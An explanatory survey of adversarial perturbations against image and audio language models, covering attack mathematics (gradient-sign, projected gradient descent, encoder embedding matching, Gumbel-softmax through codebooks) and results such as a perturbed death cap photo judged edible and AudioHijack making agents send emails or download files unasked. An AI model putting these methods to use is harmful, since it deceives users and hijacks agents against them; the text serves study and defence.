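# Adversarial perturbations in images and audio: how files that look legitimate mislead multimodal models

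## What is perturbed, and how a model reads an image or a sound file

An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to an image or a recording. The file still looks or sounds ordinary to a person, but a machine-learning model misinterprets it. The models discussed here are vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text, and audio-language models, which take sound directly and answer in text or speech. Chatbots that accept photographs or spoken questions run on these models.

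In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered a photograph of a death cap, the mushroom behind most fatal mushroom poisonings. They changed its pixel values slightly, so that a person would still see a death cap but the numbers a model computes from the picture would resemble those for an oyster mushroom, which is edible. In their example, one user posted the altered photograph and recommended foraging mushrooms for soup, and a second user asked Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, to confirm the advice. Grok said the mushroom was safe to eat.

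This is one staged exchange, so it doesn't show how often the attack succeeds. It does show that the error arose when software turned the picture into numbers, before Grok replied. The reply would have been sensible for a photograph of oyster mushrooms.

### From image file to answer

A JPEG or PNG file holds compressed data, which software decodes into a grid of pixels. Each pixel has three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and an attacker changes these numbers.

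Then the software resizes the picture. Gemma 3, an open vision-language model from Google, works on squares of 896 × 896 pixels, so a 12-megapixel phone photograph keeps only about a fifteenth of its pixels. Other models have no fixed input size. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen series moved to "dynamic resolution". The software still resizes the whole image, but the amount of visual data passed to the model grows with the image in small steps. InternVL, another open family, adds data a whole tile at a time. With all these methods, the array of numbers that reaches the model usually differs from the one in the file somebody checked.

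The encoder then turns pixels into embeddings, lists of numbers that the language model can use. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the encoder in Gemma 3, a network named SigLIP with about 417 million parameters. It divides the picture into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, each 14 × 14 pixels, and computes one embedding for each of the 4,096 patches. Each embedding also depends on the rest of the picture, because the network mixes information between patches. Averaging over blocks of 4 × 4 patches then reduces the 4,096 embeddings to 256, and a linear projection gives each one the same length as the language model's embeddings for pieces of text.

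About 2.4 million colour values therefore become 256 visual tokens. A token is the unit in which a language model handles its input. The ratio varies by model. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small two-layer network that merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one token. It also describes a side route that carries features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. By the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025), an 896 × 896 image becomes 784 tokens in Qwen3-VL and 1,024 in its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL.

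*A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors then enter the language model's context like any other token embeddings. The language model doesn't process the pixels itself. If the embeddings it receives resemble those of an oyster mushroom, it will answer about oyster mushrooms, and the better it follows instructions, the more helpful that answer will be.

"Resemble" here refers to how close two embeddings are. Developers commonly train encoders on pictures paired with captions, a method that OpenAI's CLIP model made standard, so that a picture's embedding is close to that of a fitting caption. Pictures of similar things also end up with embeddings close together. A perturbation moves a picture's embedding away from those of similar pictures and places it among those of something else. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety training is irrelevant to such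 an attack, since the model is already answering honestly, but about the wrong picture. That seems right for misreadings of this kind, though it would not cover an attack that aims to make the model break its own rules.

### From sound file to answer

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure readings, called the waveform. Many audio-language models begin by resampling it to 16,000 readings a second, a rate that cannot represent frequencies above 8,000 hertz. This resampling removes any perturbation at pitches too high for people to hear, so attackers cannot hide one there.

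The next step turns the waveform into a spectrum that changes over time. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives typical settings. Every 10 milliseconds, the software takes a 25-millisecond slice (400 readings) and measures the energy in each of 128 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, so they are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, which roughly matches how human hearing separates pitches. The result is a picture of the sound, 128 values tall and 100 columns wide for every second. The encoder then shortens it sixteenfold, to 6.25 vectors a second, so each vector covers 160 milliseconds, about the length of a short syllable.

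What happens between the encoder and the language model differs more for sound than for images. Older voice assistants put a speech recogniser in front and passed only its transcript on. Newer systems skip the transcript, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, sort them by how they join sound to text:

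- With discrete tokens, the model compares each stretch of sound with a fixed codebook and keeps only the number of the nearest entry. The language model then treats these numbers as extra words in its vocabulary. SpeechGPT has 1,000 such sound-words; GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio have more than 16,300.
- With continuous features, there is no codebook. An adapter projects the encoder's output straight into the space of text embeddings, much as Gemma 3 does with patches.
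- Hybrid models, such as Kimi-Audio, combine tokenised sound with projected features.

Of the 13 models that Chen and colleagues examined, nine use continuous features, three use discrete tokens and one is a hybrid. The categories can overlap, as in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), which describes a model with both a continuous encoder that produces 25 embeddings a second and a separate tokeniser whose tokens each cover 40 milliseconds.

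A codebook makes an attack harder because it rounds away slight changes that continuous features would preserve. A change has an effect only if it is large enough to move the sound to a different entry. Because of the rounding, an attacker also can't calculate in the usual way how the output depends on the waveform, and has to approximate it.

### How large a change: norms, budgets and decibels

The perturbation is the list of differences obtained by subtracting the original image from the altered one, value by value. To measure how small it is, researchers use a norm, which condenses the list into one number.

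The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single value. Most image studies cap this norm, and the cap is called the perturbation budget, written ε. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, so all 2.4 million values in an 896 × 896 image can change, and usually most do.

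The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and it limits the total change without limiting any one value. If brightness is measured from 0 to 1, changing every colour value in that same 896 × 896 image by the full 8 steps gives an L2 norm of about 49. Turning only a single square of 28 × 28 pixels from black to white gives almost the same figure. The first change is a faint grain over the whole picture and the second is an obvious white square, which is a good reason not to compare budgets across norms or treat either norm as a measure of visibility. Visibility also depends on the content of the picture, since eight steps show more in a clear sky than in gravel.

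Zhang and colleagues used 8/255 by default. They used only 4/255 to make a chatbot prefer one smartwatch over another, but needed 32/255, an eighth of the full range, for photographs of medicine boxes. They suspect the names printed on the boxes gave the models a competing source of information.

For sound the usual figure is the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the recording with the power of the perturbation:

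SNR in decibels = 10 × log₁₀ (power of the recording ÷ power of the perturbation)

A higher ratio means a quieter perturbation. At 20 decibels the recording has 100 times the power of the perturbation, and at 30 decibels it has 1,000 times the power, or about 32 times the amplitude. Chen and colleagues report average ratios between 28.6 and 30.1 decibels for perturbations that they shaped to resemble the echo of a room. However, they measured the change from a copy of the recording that already had an echo, not from the original without the echo. The ratios therefore don't count the echo itself as a change, and a listener who knew the original might well hear more difference than they would expect at 30 decibels.

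### What the attacker knows and wants

The same perturbation budget can mean very different things depending on what the attacker knew. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST as AI 100-2, distinguishes attacks by the attacker's knowledge.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how a small change to each pixel value would shift the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, which may include the model's confidence scores or only its final answer. Recent black-box methods are reported to typically need fewer than 1,000 attempts against ordinary classifiers. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its weights.

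An attacker who lacks the weights can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a public model to which they have full access, and hope that it transfers to the closed one. Zhang and colleagues made the death cap picture this way, using public CLIP encoders and no inside knowledge of Grok. They add that a real attacker could try several versions through a programming interface or a private account and publish only the one that works. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, assumed access to the weights of the audio-language model they attacked, arguing that many companies release their models or close relatives of them. A successful attack with full access proves that the model has a weakness, but the operator of a closed service learns little from it until someone shows that the perturbation transfers.

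An untargeted attack only has to make the model wrong, while a targeted attack has to make it report a particular thing. When Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of ten celebrities so that models would mistake one for another, Grok 4.2 failed to name the right person in 95.6% of cases but named the celebrity the attack was targeting in only 54.4%. It therefore matters which of these goals a quoted success rate measures.

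With generative models, an attacker can also pursue a more ambitious goal, controlling the reply itself. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates this on PaliGemma 2, another open Google model, with full access to the model. Given an unperturbed image of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?", the model answered "stop". One perturbation changed the answer to "go", and another changed it to "eject", which a classifier with two categories could not have produced. Chen and colleagues went further with audio-language models that can operate tools, using recordings to trigger web searches, downloads and emails that the user had not requested.

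### What a perturbation is not

Several other tricks with images and recordings get the same headlines, and it helps to ask in each case who or what goes wrong.

An attacker can write an instruction into a picture, either in plain type or in a shade so close to the background that people overlook it. The model reads the text correctly and follows it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A perturbation, by contrast, contains no text and makes the model misread the file. In practice the two overlap, because a perturbation designed to control the reply can have the same effect as a hidden instruction. Chen and colleagues call their method auditory prompt injection, although no listener could pick out a spoken command in it.

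An adversarial perturbation makes a model misinterpret a file while leaving its visible content nearly intact. A deepfake, by contrast, is meant to deceive people. It shows or voices something that never happened, and a model that describes it accurately has not misread the file.

Steganography, the hiding of data inside an innocent-looking file, may also alter pixel values by a step or two, but it does so to carry a message to a recipient who knows how to extract it, regardless of how a model interprets the picture. Malware in a media file attacks the software that opens the file, often through a flaw in the decoder, whereas a perturbed photograph decodes normally and carries no code.

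### From spam filters to chatbots

Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea of adversarial perturbation to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. The modern form dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy's group and Battista Biggio's group independently used gradients to compute the changes. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples" and produced a set of plainly different pictures that an image classifier labelled as ostriches. By 2018 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had applied the method to speech recognition, producing a waveform that sounds almost the same as the original but is transcribed as any text the attacker chooses. Attacks on vision-language models followed in 2023, when Eugene Bagdasaryan's group used images and sounds to plant instructions in multimodal models and Luke Bailey's group steered generative models with perturbed images. Zhang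 and colleagues concede that the harm from fooling classifiers was questionable, since people could easily check the labels, but argue that this no longer holds once millions of users ask a chatbot whether a photograph is genuine or a mushroom is safe.

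## Why small changes redirect a vision-language model: theory and tests with full access

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums, and that even a plain weighted sum has this weakness. Researchers had first offered nearly the opposite explanation, that networks are too irregular, with decision surfaces that bend so often that pockets of error sit beside every correct answer.

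### Many small pushes in the same direction

Suppose a model scores a picture by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values (224 × 224 × 3), here scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose also that every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, with some of each, and that an attacker may change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031.

An attacker who knows the weights raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. Each change then pushes the score up by a tiny amount, and none of them cancel:

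150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.72

If the attacker picks the signs at random, about half the changes push up and half push down. What is left over typically grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.012

The chosen signs move the score about 388 times as far as random signs do, although both change every pixel value by the same amount.

Suppose the score is the logarithm of the odds that a picture shows an oyster mushroom rather than a death cap. If a model starts at a 5% probability of oyster mushroom, the chosen changes add 4.72 to the score and raise that probability to 86%. The random changes raise it only to about 5.1%.

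Goodfellow and colleagues write the general result as εmn, where ε is the budget per pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. The budget stays fixed, while the number of values can grow very large. The figure of 4.72 depends on the made-up weight of 0.001, but the ratio between the effects of chosen and random signs does not. Real weights vary in size, which lowers the ratio a little, to about 310 if the weights follow a bell curve.

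"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests this on a model that really is a weighted sum, a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read the altered digits without difficulty, even though the budget of 0.25 let each pixel change by a quarter of the full range, because the original digits are almost pure black and white.

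### Following the gradient

A network is not a weighted sum, but for a small enough change it behaves nearly like one. The gradient supplies the weights. For each pixel value, it gives the rate at which the loss (a number that measures how wrong the model is) would rise if that value rose slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains networks, computes all 150,528 rates in one pass. The attacker then moves every value by the full budget in the direction of its sign:

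altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. On handwritten digits, again with a budget of 0.25, it made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On ordinary photographs, a much smaller change can be enough. With a budget of 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, the method changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, gave to a photograph.

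They also trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size added, but these networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of the images altered using the gradient. In a space with that many dimensions, a random direction is almost always close to perpendicular to the direction of the attack, so training on noise did very little to prepare the networks for it.

One step has a drawback. The gradient describes the network only near the starting picture, and by the end of a full-budget step it may point the wrong way. The remedy is projected gradient descent, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents as the more powerful, multi-step version of the same attack:

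next image = Π [current image + α × sign(gradient at the current image)]

Here α is the step size, which is much smaller than the budget, and the attacker recomputes the gradient after every step. Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. With a budget of 8 brightness steps, a red value that started at 120 and has reached 130 goes back to 128. For a targeted attack, the loss measures how far the model's output is from the chosen wrong answer, so the attacker lowers the loss instead of raising it.

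### Aiming at the encoder

With a vision-language model, the attacker has to decide where to measure the loss. One option is the very end: choose a reply and raise its probability, with gradients that run back through the language model, the projector and the encoder. The projector is the part that converts the encoder's output into the form the language model takes. The other option is to stop at the encoder and match embeddings:

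maximise cos( E(x + δ), E(t) ), with no value of δ larger than ε in size

E is the encoder, x the original picture, δ the perturbation and t the target, for example a photograph of oyster mushrooms. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A caption can also be the target, because encoders like CLIP place matching captions near their pictures. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe this objective as typical of existing targeted attacks, usually with one embedding that summarises the whole picture, in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*.

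Because the language model receives only embeddings, an attack that ignores it can still control what it writes. Write the reply as

reply = L( P( E(x) ), q )

where P is the projector, L the language model and q the user's question. The picture enters this expression in one place only. If the altered picture had exactly the embeddings of the target, the language model would receive exactly the input that the target produces, and no training of the language model could separate the two.

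An attacker never matches the target embedding exactly with a small perturbation, so the attack relies on similar embeddings leading to similar replies, as they do for two ordinary photographs of oyster mushrooms.

The approximation can fail, though, because the summary embedding may match while the embeddings of individual patches, which many language models receive, keep traces of the original picture. Qwen3-VL's side route should add to the problem, because an attack that matches only the encoder's final output doesn't control the features on that route. For a similar reason, Cao and colleagues target the next stage, the Q-Former, a projector that condenses a picture into 32 vectors, each of which can capture a different aspect of the scene. In their example, the altered picture changes the model's answer about the colour of a pedestrian's coat but not its answers about the road, which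 would be hard to achieve by attacking a single summary embedding.

### Competing explanations

These methods work, but their success doesn't explain why networks are so sensitive. The linear account is one possible explanation, and it makes testable predictions. If the direction of a change matters more than the exact starting point, errors should fill broad regions instead of scattered pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a picture step by step along the gradient-sign direction and found wrong answers in long continuous stretches.

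Less linear models should also resist adversarial changes better. In tests, radial basis function (RBF) networks, which respond strongly only near particular stored points, misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but their average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. The errors don't seem to be quirks of individual networks. Twelve networks with different random starting points, averaged together, still misclassified 91.1% of the examples made against the whole group.

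*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against the linear account. Many networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and the paper's method finds where a straight line through the input space crosses from one piece to the next. If the linear account were literally true, a picture and its altered version would lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and lines in the gradient-sign direction crossed more joins than lines in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the account's basic assumption, which seems right for the literal version. But the arithmetic above only requires the effect of the change to grow steadily along the line, and it can do so even when the line crosses many pieces.

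Other researchers emphasise the number of dimensions. A budget of 8/255 on every value of a 224 × 224 picture allows a total straight-line move of about 12, even though no value changes by more than 0.031. Every picture is therefore surrounded by a huge number of others that look the same to a person, and training data includes almost none of them. Networks do behave oddly on inputs that their training data doesn't cover. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed pure random noise to a digit classifier, it assigned 98.35% of the noise images to some digit with more than 50% probability.

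This explanation predicts that larger inputs make models more vulnerable and that every kind of model is affected. The RBF network is a counterexample to the second prediction. It received the same 784 pixel values as the other digit classifiers, but gave no confident answer to any of the noise images. It generalises too poorly to replace a modern network, but it shows that having many input dimensions is not enough to make a model vulnerable.

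In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute this vulnerability to the data. They argue that photographs contain patterns that predict the label, but that people don't use and a slight change can reverse. They call these patterns non-robust features. Training for accuracy rewards the use of any predictive pattern, so a network comes to rely on non-robust features as well as on those people use, such as ears and whiskers. A perturbation misleads the network by adding the faint patterns of another class.

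Ilyas and colleagues tested this theory by altering each training picture towards a different class and labelling it as that class, so a picture that plainly showed a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary photographs well, which would be hard to explain unless the perturbations contained real information about the classes. They also found that a network trained on pictures without the brittle patterns was harder to mislead, as the theory predicts.

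Later papers have narrowed the claim.

- *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, which would make them less alien than they look, while others are artefacts of a particular dataset.
- *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard. If these features were as useful as ordinary ones, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. The title gives the paper's verdict.
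- *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points to perturbations that don't use such features at all. It calls them adversarial bugs, blind spots that belong to one particular set of weights.

The objection about bugs is the most damaging one to the claim that the theory covers every case, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that the theory explains many cases.

### Features that share directions

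More recent work looks inside the network. A ResNet-18 classifier reads 1,000 ImageNet categories from a list of 512 numbers. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so the directions for different categories have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition. When the network reads off how strongly one feature is present, it also picks up a little of everything that overlaps with it:

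reading of feature j = activation of j + sum over other features i of (activation of i × overlap of i with j)

An ordinary picture activates few features at once, so the sum stays small, but an attacker can activate many. Suppose the "ambulance" feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.05 each, and a perturbation raises each of those by a barely noticeable 0.2. The reading for "ambulance" then rises by 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1, as if an ambulance were there. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear argument, with features in place of pixels, but this explanation also predicts which directions are dangerous.

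Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested that prediction in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). They built small networks that had to squeeze many classes through a narrow layer, and calculated the best perturbation from the overlaps between the classes' directions. Projected gradient descent, which did not use this calculation, found almost the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.00 for random directions. When the layer was wide enough for every class to have its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The researchers also use the overlaps to explain why perturbations carry over between models.

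Results for image classifiers were more mixed. In one example, an attack that made a classifier label a truck as a car also suppressed "horse" and boosted "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. When the network had to represent the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with two numbers, the correlation between the predicted and actual patterns was 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation fell to 0.16.

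That low figure is a problem for superposition as a general explanation. Attacks on the unsqueezed network still succeeded, and the overlaps between its class directions explained little about how. The tightly squeezed network classified only 58.7% of unaltered pictures correctly. Stevinson and colleagues show that strong weight decay, an ordinary training setting, can bring the correlation back to 0.79 without any built-in squeeze. They claim that superposition is sufficient, but not necessary, to create the weakness.

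Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause. In toy networks that stored 100 features in 20 units, increasing superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and training against attacks reduced superposition. However, vulnerability dropped at the point where features settled into opposite pairs, so how features overlap matters as well as how much.

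In ResNet18, a real network, they could run the experiment in only one direction, by changing robustness and looking for a change in superposition. Versions trained to resist attacks had internal activations that were easier to break down into separate features, which is consistent with less superposition but measures it only indirectly. They had no way to change the superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness, which would be the most important test.

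These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, since in all of them many small contributions add up, and they differ only in what those contributions are. A brittle pattern in the data may well be one whose direction overlaps with the wrong class, which is how Stevinson and colleagues reinterpret non-robust features. But all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers and toy networks. It probably applies to the encoders of vision-language models, which are networks of the same general kind, but the practical tests on those models don't depend on which theory is right.

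### Tests on the encoder alone

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four open models using only their encoders. They matched embeddings by mean squared error, which also penalises differences in length that cosine similarity ignores. For the targeted test, they paired 1,000 ImageNet pictures with randomly chosen targets, so the attack might have to make a model describe a picture of a dog as a lamp. Each model described the altered picture in one sentence, and a separate language model judged whether the description fitted the target. In the untargeted test, the attack succeeded if the description differed in meaning from the model's description of the original picture.

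| Model | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

These budgets are about 13/255 and 51/255. Zini and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible, which is hard to believe for most photographs at 51/255, a fifth of the brightness range.

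The untargeted column has no reported control with random noise of the same size. Without one, we can't tell how many descriptions changed in meaning because of the computed pattern and how many the judge counted as changed because of small differences in wording. The linear argument suggests that random noise at 13/255 would have far less effect, so the computed pattern probably caused most of the changes. The targeted column is more reliable because descriptions rarely match unrelated targets by chance, and the same judge found a match in no more than 2% of the Phi-3.5-Vision cases.

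Phi-3.5-Vision's untargeted result of 93% contradicts Zini and colleagues' description of the model as highly robust. Its embeddings evidently moved a long way, but not to the target. The attack also has to hook into each encoder at a suitable layer, and Zini and colleagues note that the models differ in which layers they expose. If the layer was poorly chosen, the results would look the same as if the model were robust.

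Attackers would want to ignore the language model because attacking through the encoder alone takes less computation. The encoder holds 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in these models. On Qwen2.5-VL, an attack through the encoder took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

### One object, four tasks

An attack optimised for one reply may leave the model's other answers unchanged, so a wrong caption doesn't prove that the model has misread the picture in general. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CrossVLAD, a benchmark that checks whether an attack works across tasks. It has 3,000 photographs in which the attack must make the model mistake one object for another, such as a bicycle for a motorcycle. It tests the model on four tasks: describing the picture, finding all the objects, naming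 what is in a given region, and locating the false object. With unaltered pictures, none of the three models tested made the intended mistake on all four tasks, and the rate on any single task was at most 2.6%.

The CRAFT attack moves the encoder's features for the patches containing the object towards the word for the false object and away from the words for other objects. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, it succeeded on all four tasks at once for 47.1% of pictures on Florence-2, 48.5% on UnifiedIO-2 and 28.6% on OFA.

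An attack that optimised only the caption did better on captions but worse overall. On Florence-2, it produced the false caption 93.5% of the time but fooled the model on all four tasks only 21.3% of the time. A study that tested only captions would have wrongly ranked it above the other attack.

CRAFT's success rates on the four separate tasks for Florence-2 were 76.5%, 56.5%, 84.9% and 64.9%. If success on each task were independent of the others, the attack would succeed on all four in about 24% of cases, but it did so in 47.1%. Part of the difference arises because some pictures are easier to attack, but it would also be expected if the attack changes a representation that all the tasks share. When Zhao and colleagues used features from the whole picture instead of from chosen patches, the rate for all four tasks fell from 47.1% to 15%.

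These numbers aren't directly comparable with those for random targets, because CrossVLAD uses plausible swaps. CRAFT did best when it replaced an object with another from the same category, such as one animal with another. It generally did poorly at changing animals into kitchen objects.

### One pattern for many pictures

The perturbations described so far were each made for one picture, but a universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that an attacker can add to any picture. In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) designed such patterns for models that answer questions about several pictures at once. They considered an attacker who posts a few images on a web page and doesn't control the others.

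LAMP needs access to the language model as well as the encoder. It computes its patterns using Mantis-CLIP, an open model for multi-image questions, and interferes with attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the others. One part of the objective makes the tokens of unaltered pictures draw more heavily on those of altered ones, to spread the disturbance. Another part weakens the link between a picture and its label in the prompt ("image 1", "image 2"), so that the attack works wherever the altered picture appears.

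With two patterns and a perturbation budget of 12/255, LAMP had an average success rate of 71.9% on Mantis-CLIP across five benchmarks. The average across seven models, six of which were not used to compute the patterns, was 75.8%.

Ishmam and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success, including answers the model would have got wrong without the attack, and their main results don't give the error rate on unaltered pictures. Two results suggest that these background errors matter. LAMP scored higher on Qwen-VL-Chat (79.9%) than on the model it was computed for, where a perturbation normally works best. On NLVR2, a set of true-or-false statements about pairs of photographs, it averaged 59.7%, when random guessing would be wrong half the time. The comparison with earlier attacks, the best of which averaged 51.5% on Mantis-CLIP, is more reliable because both figures include the same background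 errors.

### One picture, many questions

An attacker who posts a picture usually can't choose what people will ask about it. This should hardly matter if the attack matches embeddings, because the encoders described here process the picture without the question. It matters more if the attack optimises a particular reply, because the reply depends on both the picture and the question.

Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Answer It or Not?*, studied the second kind as a way to protect privacy. They altered 200 photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, to try to make BLIP-2, an open vision-language model, refuse private questions ("How old is this woman?") but still answer harmless ones ("Is there any building?"). They computed each perturbation using only 20% of the private questions and 5% of the harmless ones, then tested on all of them.

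The altered photographs led to the answer "unknown" for 93.0% of the private questions, while 92.4% of the answers to harmless questions stayed close to the original. So a single picture can change the answers to many questions that its maker never tried, and can even do this for one type of question while leaving answers to another largely unchanged. A small minority of the test questions were also used to compute the alterations.

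They also ran CroPA, an older method that aims to disrupt the answer to every question. It made the model answer "unknown" to 93.8% of the private questions. But even when both types of question were used to compute the perturbation, 43.1% of the harmless answers stayed nearly unchanged. An attack's success across questions can therefore be partial, and the measured rate depends on which questions the researchers chose to ask.

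### What the weights can't tell an outsider

A successful attack with full access proves that the weakness exists, but a failed one does not prove that it is absent, because a better attack may succeed, as the two results for Phi-3.5-Vision suggest. Attackers without the weights usually succeed less often than those with full access. Their images must also survive any resizing and recompression before reaching the model.

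Zini and colleagues argue that full access is nevertheless realistic, since an attacker can work on an open model and use the result against any system with the same encoder. That is fair when the encoder is the same, but operators of closed services seldom say which one they use, and further training changes it. Bai and colleagues' figures show how much less effective an attack can be on a different model. They altered photographs for BLIP-2 using six methods, then asked other models the private questions. The answers changed in 40.0% to 53.8% of cases on InstructBLIP, a close relative of BLIP-2, but in 9.5% to 13.7% on LLaVA-1.5.

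## Experiments on speech and audio-language models

Projected gradient descent works on a recording much as it does on a picture, with waveform samples in place of pixel values, but attacks on speech involve extra difficulties. A speech recogniser outputs a sequence of words rather than the single label of an image classifier, so a targeted attack has to produce every word in the right place. In audio-language models that use discrete tokens, gradients can't pass through the step that rounds the encoded audio to codebook entries. An audio-language model's reply also depends on the user's request, so a perturbation that works when the user asks for a transcript may fail when the user asks who is speaking.

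### Attacks on speech recognisers

In 2018 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked speech recognisers that used connectionist temporal classification (CTC), as Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) explain in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*. A CTC recogniser cuts the recording into short frames and gives every character a probability in each frame. Software then merges the repeats, so "ccaaatt" becomes "cat". Many frame-by-frame spellings produce the same phrase, and all of them count towards its probability, so the attacker doesn't have to decide which frame should hold which letter. With full access to the model, Carlini and Wagner chose a phrase and used the gradient to alter the recording so that the phrase became more probable. In 2019 Yao Qin's group hid such perturbations beneath louder sounds. As a step towards attacks played through a loudspeaker, the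 group also computed perturbations that still worked after simulated room echoes were added.

OpenAI's Whisper, a public recogniser that many organisations adapt for their own use, works differently. It writes its transcript one token at a time, choosing each token from a vocabulary of more than 50,000 and taking account of the tokens it has already written. This doesn't protect it from an attacker with full access. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, perturbed speech in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic to spoil the transcript, without aiming at any particular text. They measured the damage by word error rate:

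word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words actually spoken

On Polish recordings, the error rate of the medium-sized Whisper model rose from 15.3% to 118.1%. The rate can exceed 100% because a model can add words that nobody said.

### How AudioHijack takes over a reply

At the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, Chen and colleagues presented AudioHijack, a method that aims to control what an audio-language model does beyond transcription. It assumes that the attacker isn't the user. The attacker might speak in an online meeting that an assistant is recording, or post a clip that an agent later downloads. They can alter that audio but can't see or change the user's request. A user trying to bypass a model's safety rules has an easier task, because they write the request themselves and don't need to hide the attack from anyone.

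Chen and colleagues write the words they want the model to output, then adjust the recording to make those words more probable. A language model picks each token partly based on the tokens already in its reply, so once a reply opens with a false claim or a command to a tool, the rest of the reply tends to follow from it. They rejected the simplest attack, mixing a spoken command into the recording, because the user would hear it. They also rejected matching the recording's embedding to that of a written instruction, because audio and text embeddings tend to lie in separate regions even when they mean the same thing.

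This requires a gradient that runs from the reply back to the waveform, and in models with discrete tokens, rounding each stretch of sound to the nearest codebook entry interrupts it. Suppose a stretch of sound lies at a distance of 1.0 from entry A and 1.2 from entry B, so the model picks A. If a small change to the waveform moves these distances to 1.05 and 1.15, the model still picks A and the language model receives the same input. The gradient is therefore zero, and the attacker can't tell that the change was a step towards B.

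AudioHijack avoids this problem with Gumbel-softmax sampling. When it computes gradients, it treats the choice as a weighted mixture of all the entries, giving nearer entries more weight. With a simple weighting, exp(−distance) divided by the total for all three entries, B's weight in this example rises from 0.42 to 0.44, so the gradient reflects the step towards B. When the model computes its reply, it still receives one whole entry, as it would in real use. Random noise in the weights also makes the method try entries other than the nearest.

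Chen and colleagues computed each perturbation against 100 sample requests, so that it would work on requests they couldn't foresee, and tested it on 100 others. On Voxtral-Mini, an open model from Mistral, these perturbations produced the intended behaviour in more than 77% of trials with new requests. Perturbations computed for a single request did so in 18% to 65% of trials, depending on the behaviour.

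AudioHijack also acts on attention directly. When attacks failed on new requests, the model's attention had shifted from the recording to the request. The method therefore averages the recording's share of attention over all the layers of the model and adds a penalty to the loss when the average is too low:

penalty = max(chosen minimum − average attention to the recording, 0)

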